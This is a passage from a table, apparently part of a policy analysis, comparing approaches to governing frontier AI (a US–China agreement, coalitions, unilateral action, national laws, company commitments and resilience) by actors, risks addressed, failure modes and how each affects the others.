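| US–China agreement | Both governments, then other states that could build frontier AI | Loss of control, misuse and war | Neither ratifies it, or one side cheats or withdraws | Makes national limits easier, because rivals gain less from them |
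| Coalition of willing governments | Members with enough customers or suppliers to matter | Misuse and accidents involving models sold to members | Host states ignore it, or developers withhold their models | Supplies common tests, but penalties for outsiders may make China less willing to cooperate |
| One leading state acting alone | Its own government, plus allies that control key supplies | A rival's dominance, and loss of control if the leader uses its lead for safety | Smuggling, foreign chip production or military escalation | Gives the state something to trade for limits, but damages the trust a treaty needs |
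| National and state laws | Legislatures and executives, and courts if someone sues | Accidents and misuse by developers within reach of the law | Vetoes, weak duties, preemption or leakage | Builds the reporting and legal powers a treaty needs, unless a weak federal law blocks stricter states |
| Companies, auditors, insurers and employees | Company leaders, under pressure from the others | Accidents that would embarrass the company or cost it money | Companies drop promises that become expensive | Gives legislators rules to copy, or an excuse not to legislate |
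| Resilience | Agencies, budget-makers and the owners of vital services | Misuse, and loss of control of weaker systems | Harm spreads faster than defenders can respond | Buys time for the others, but open release of models makes later limits harder to enforce |
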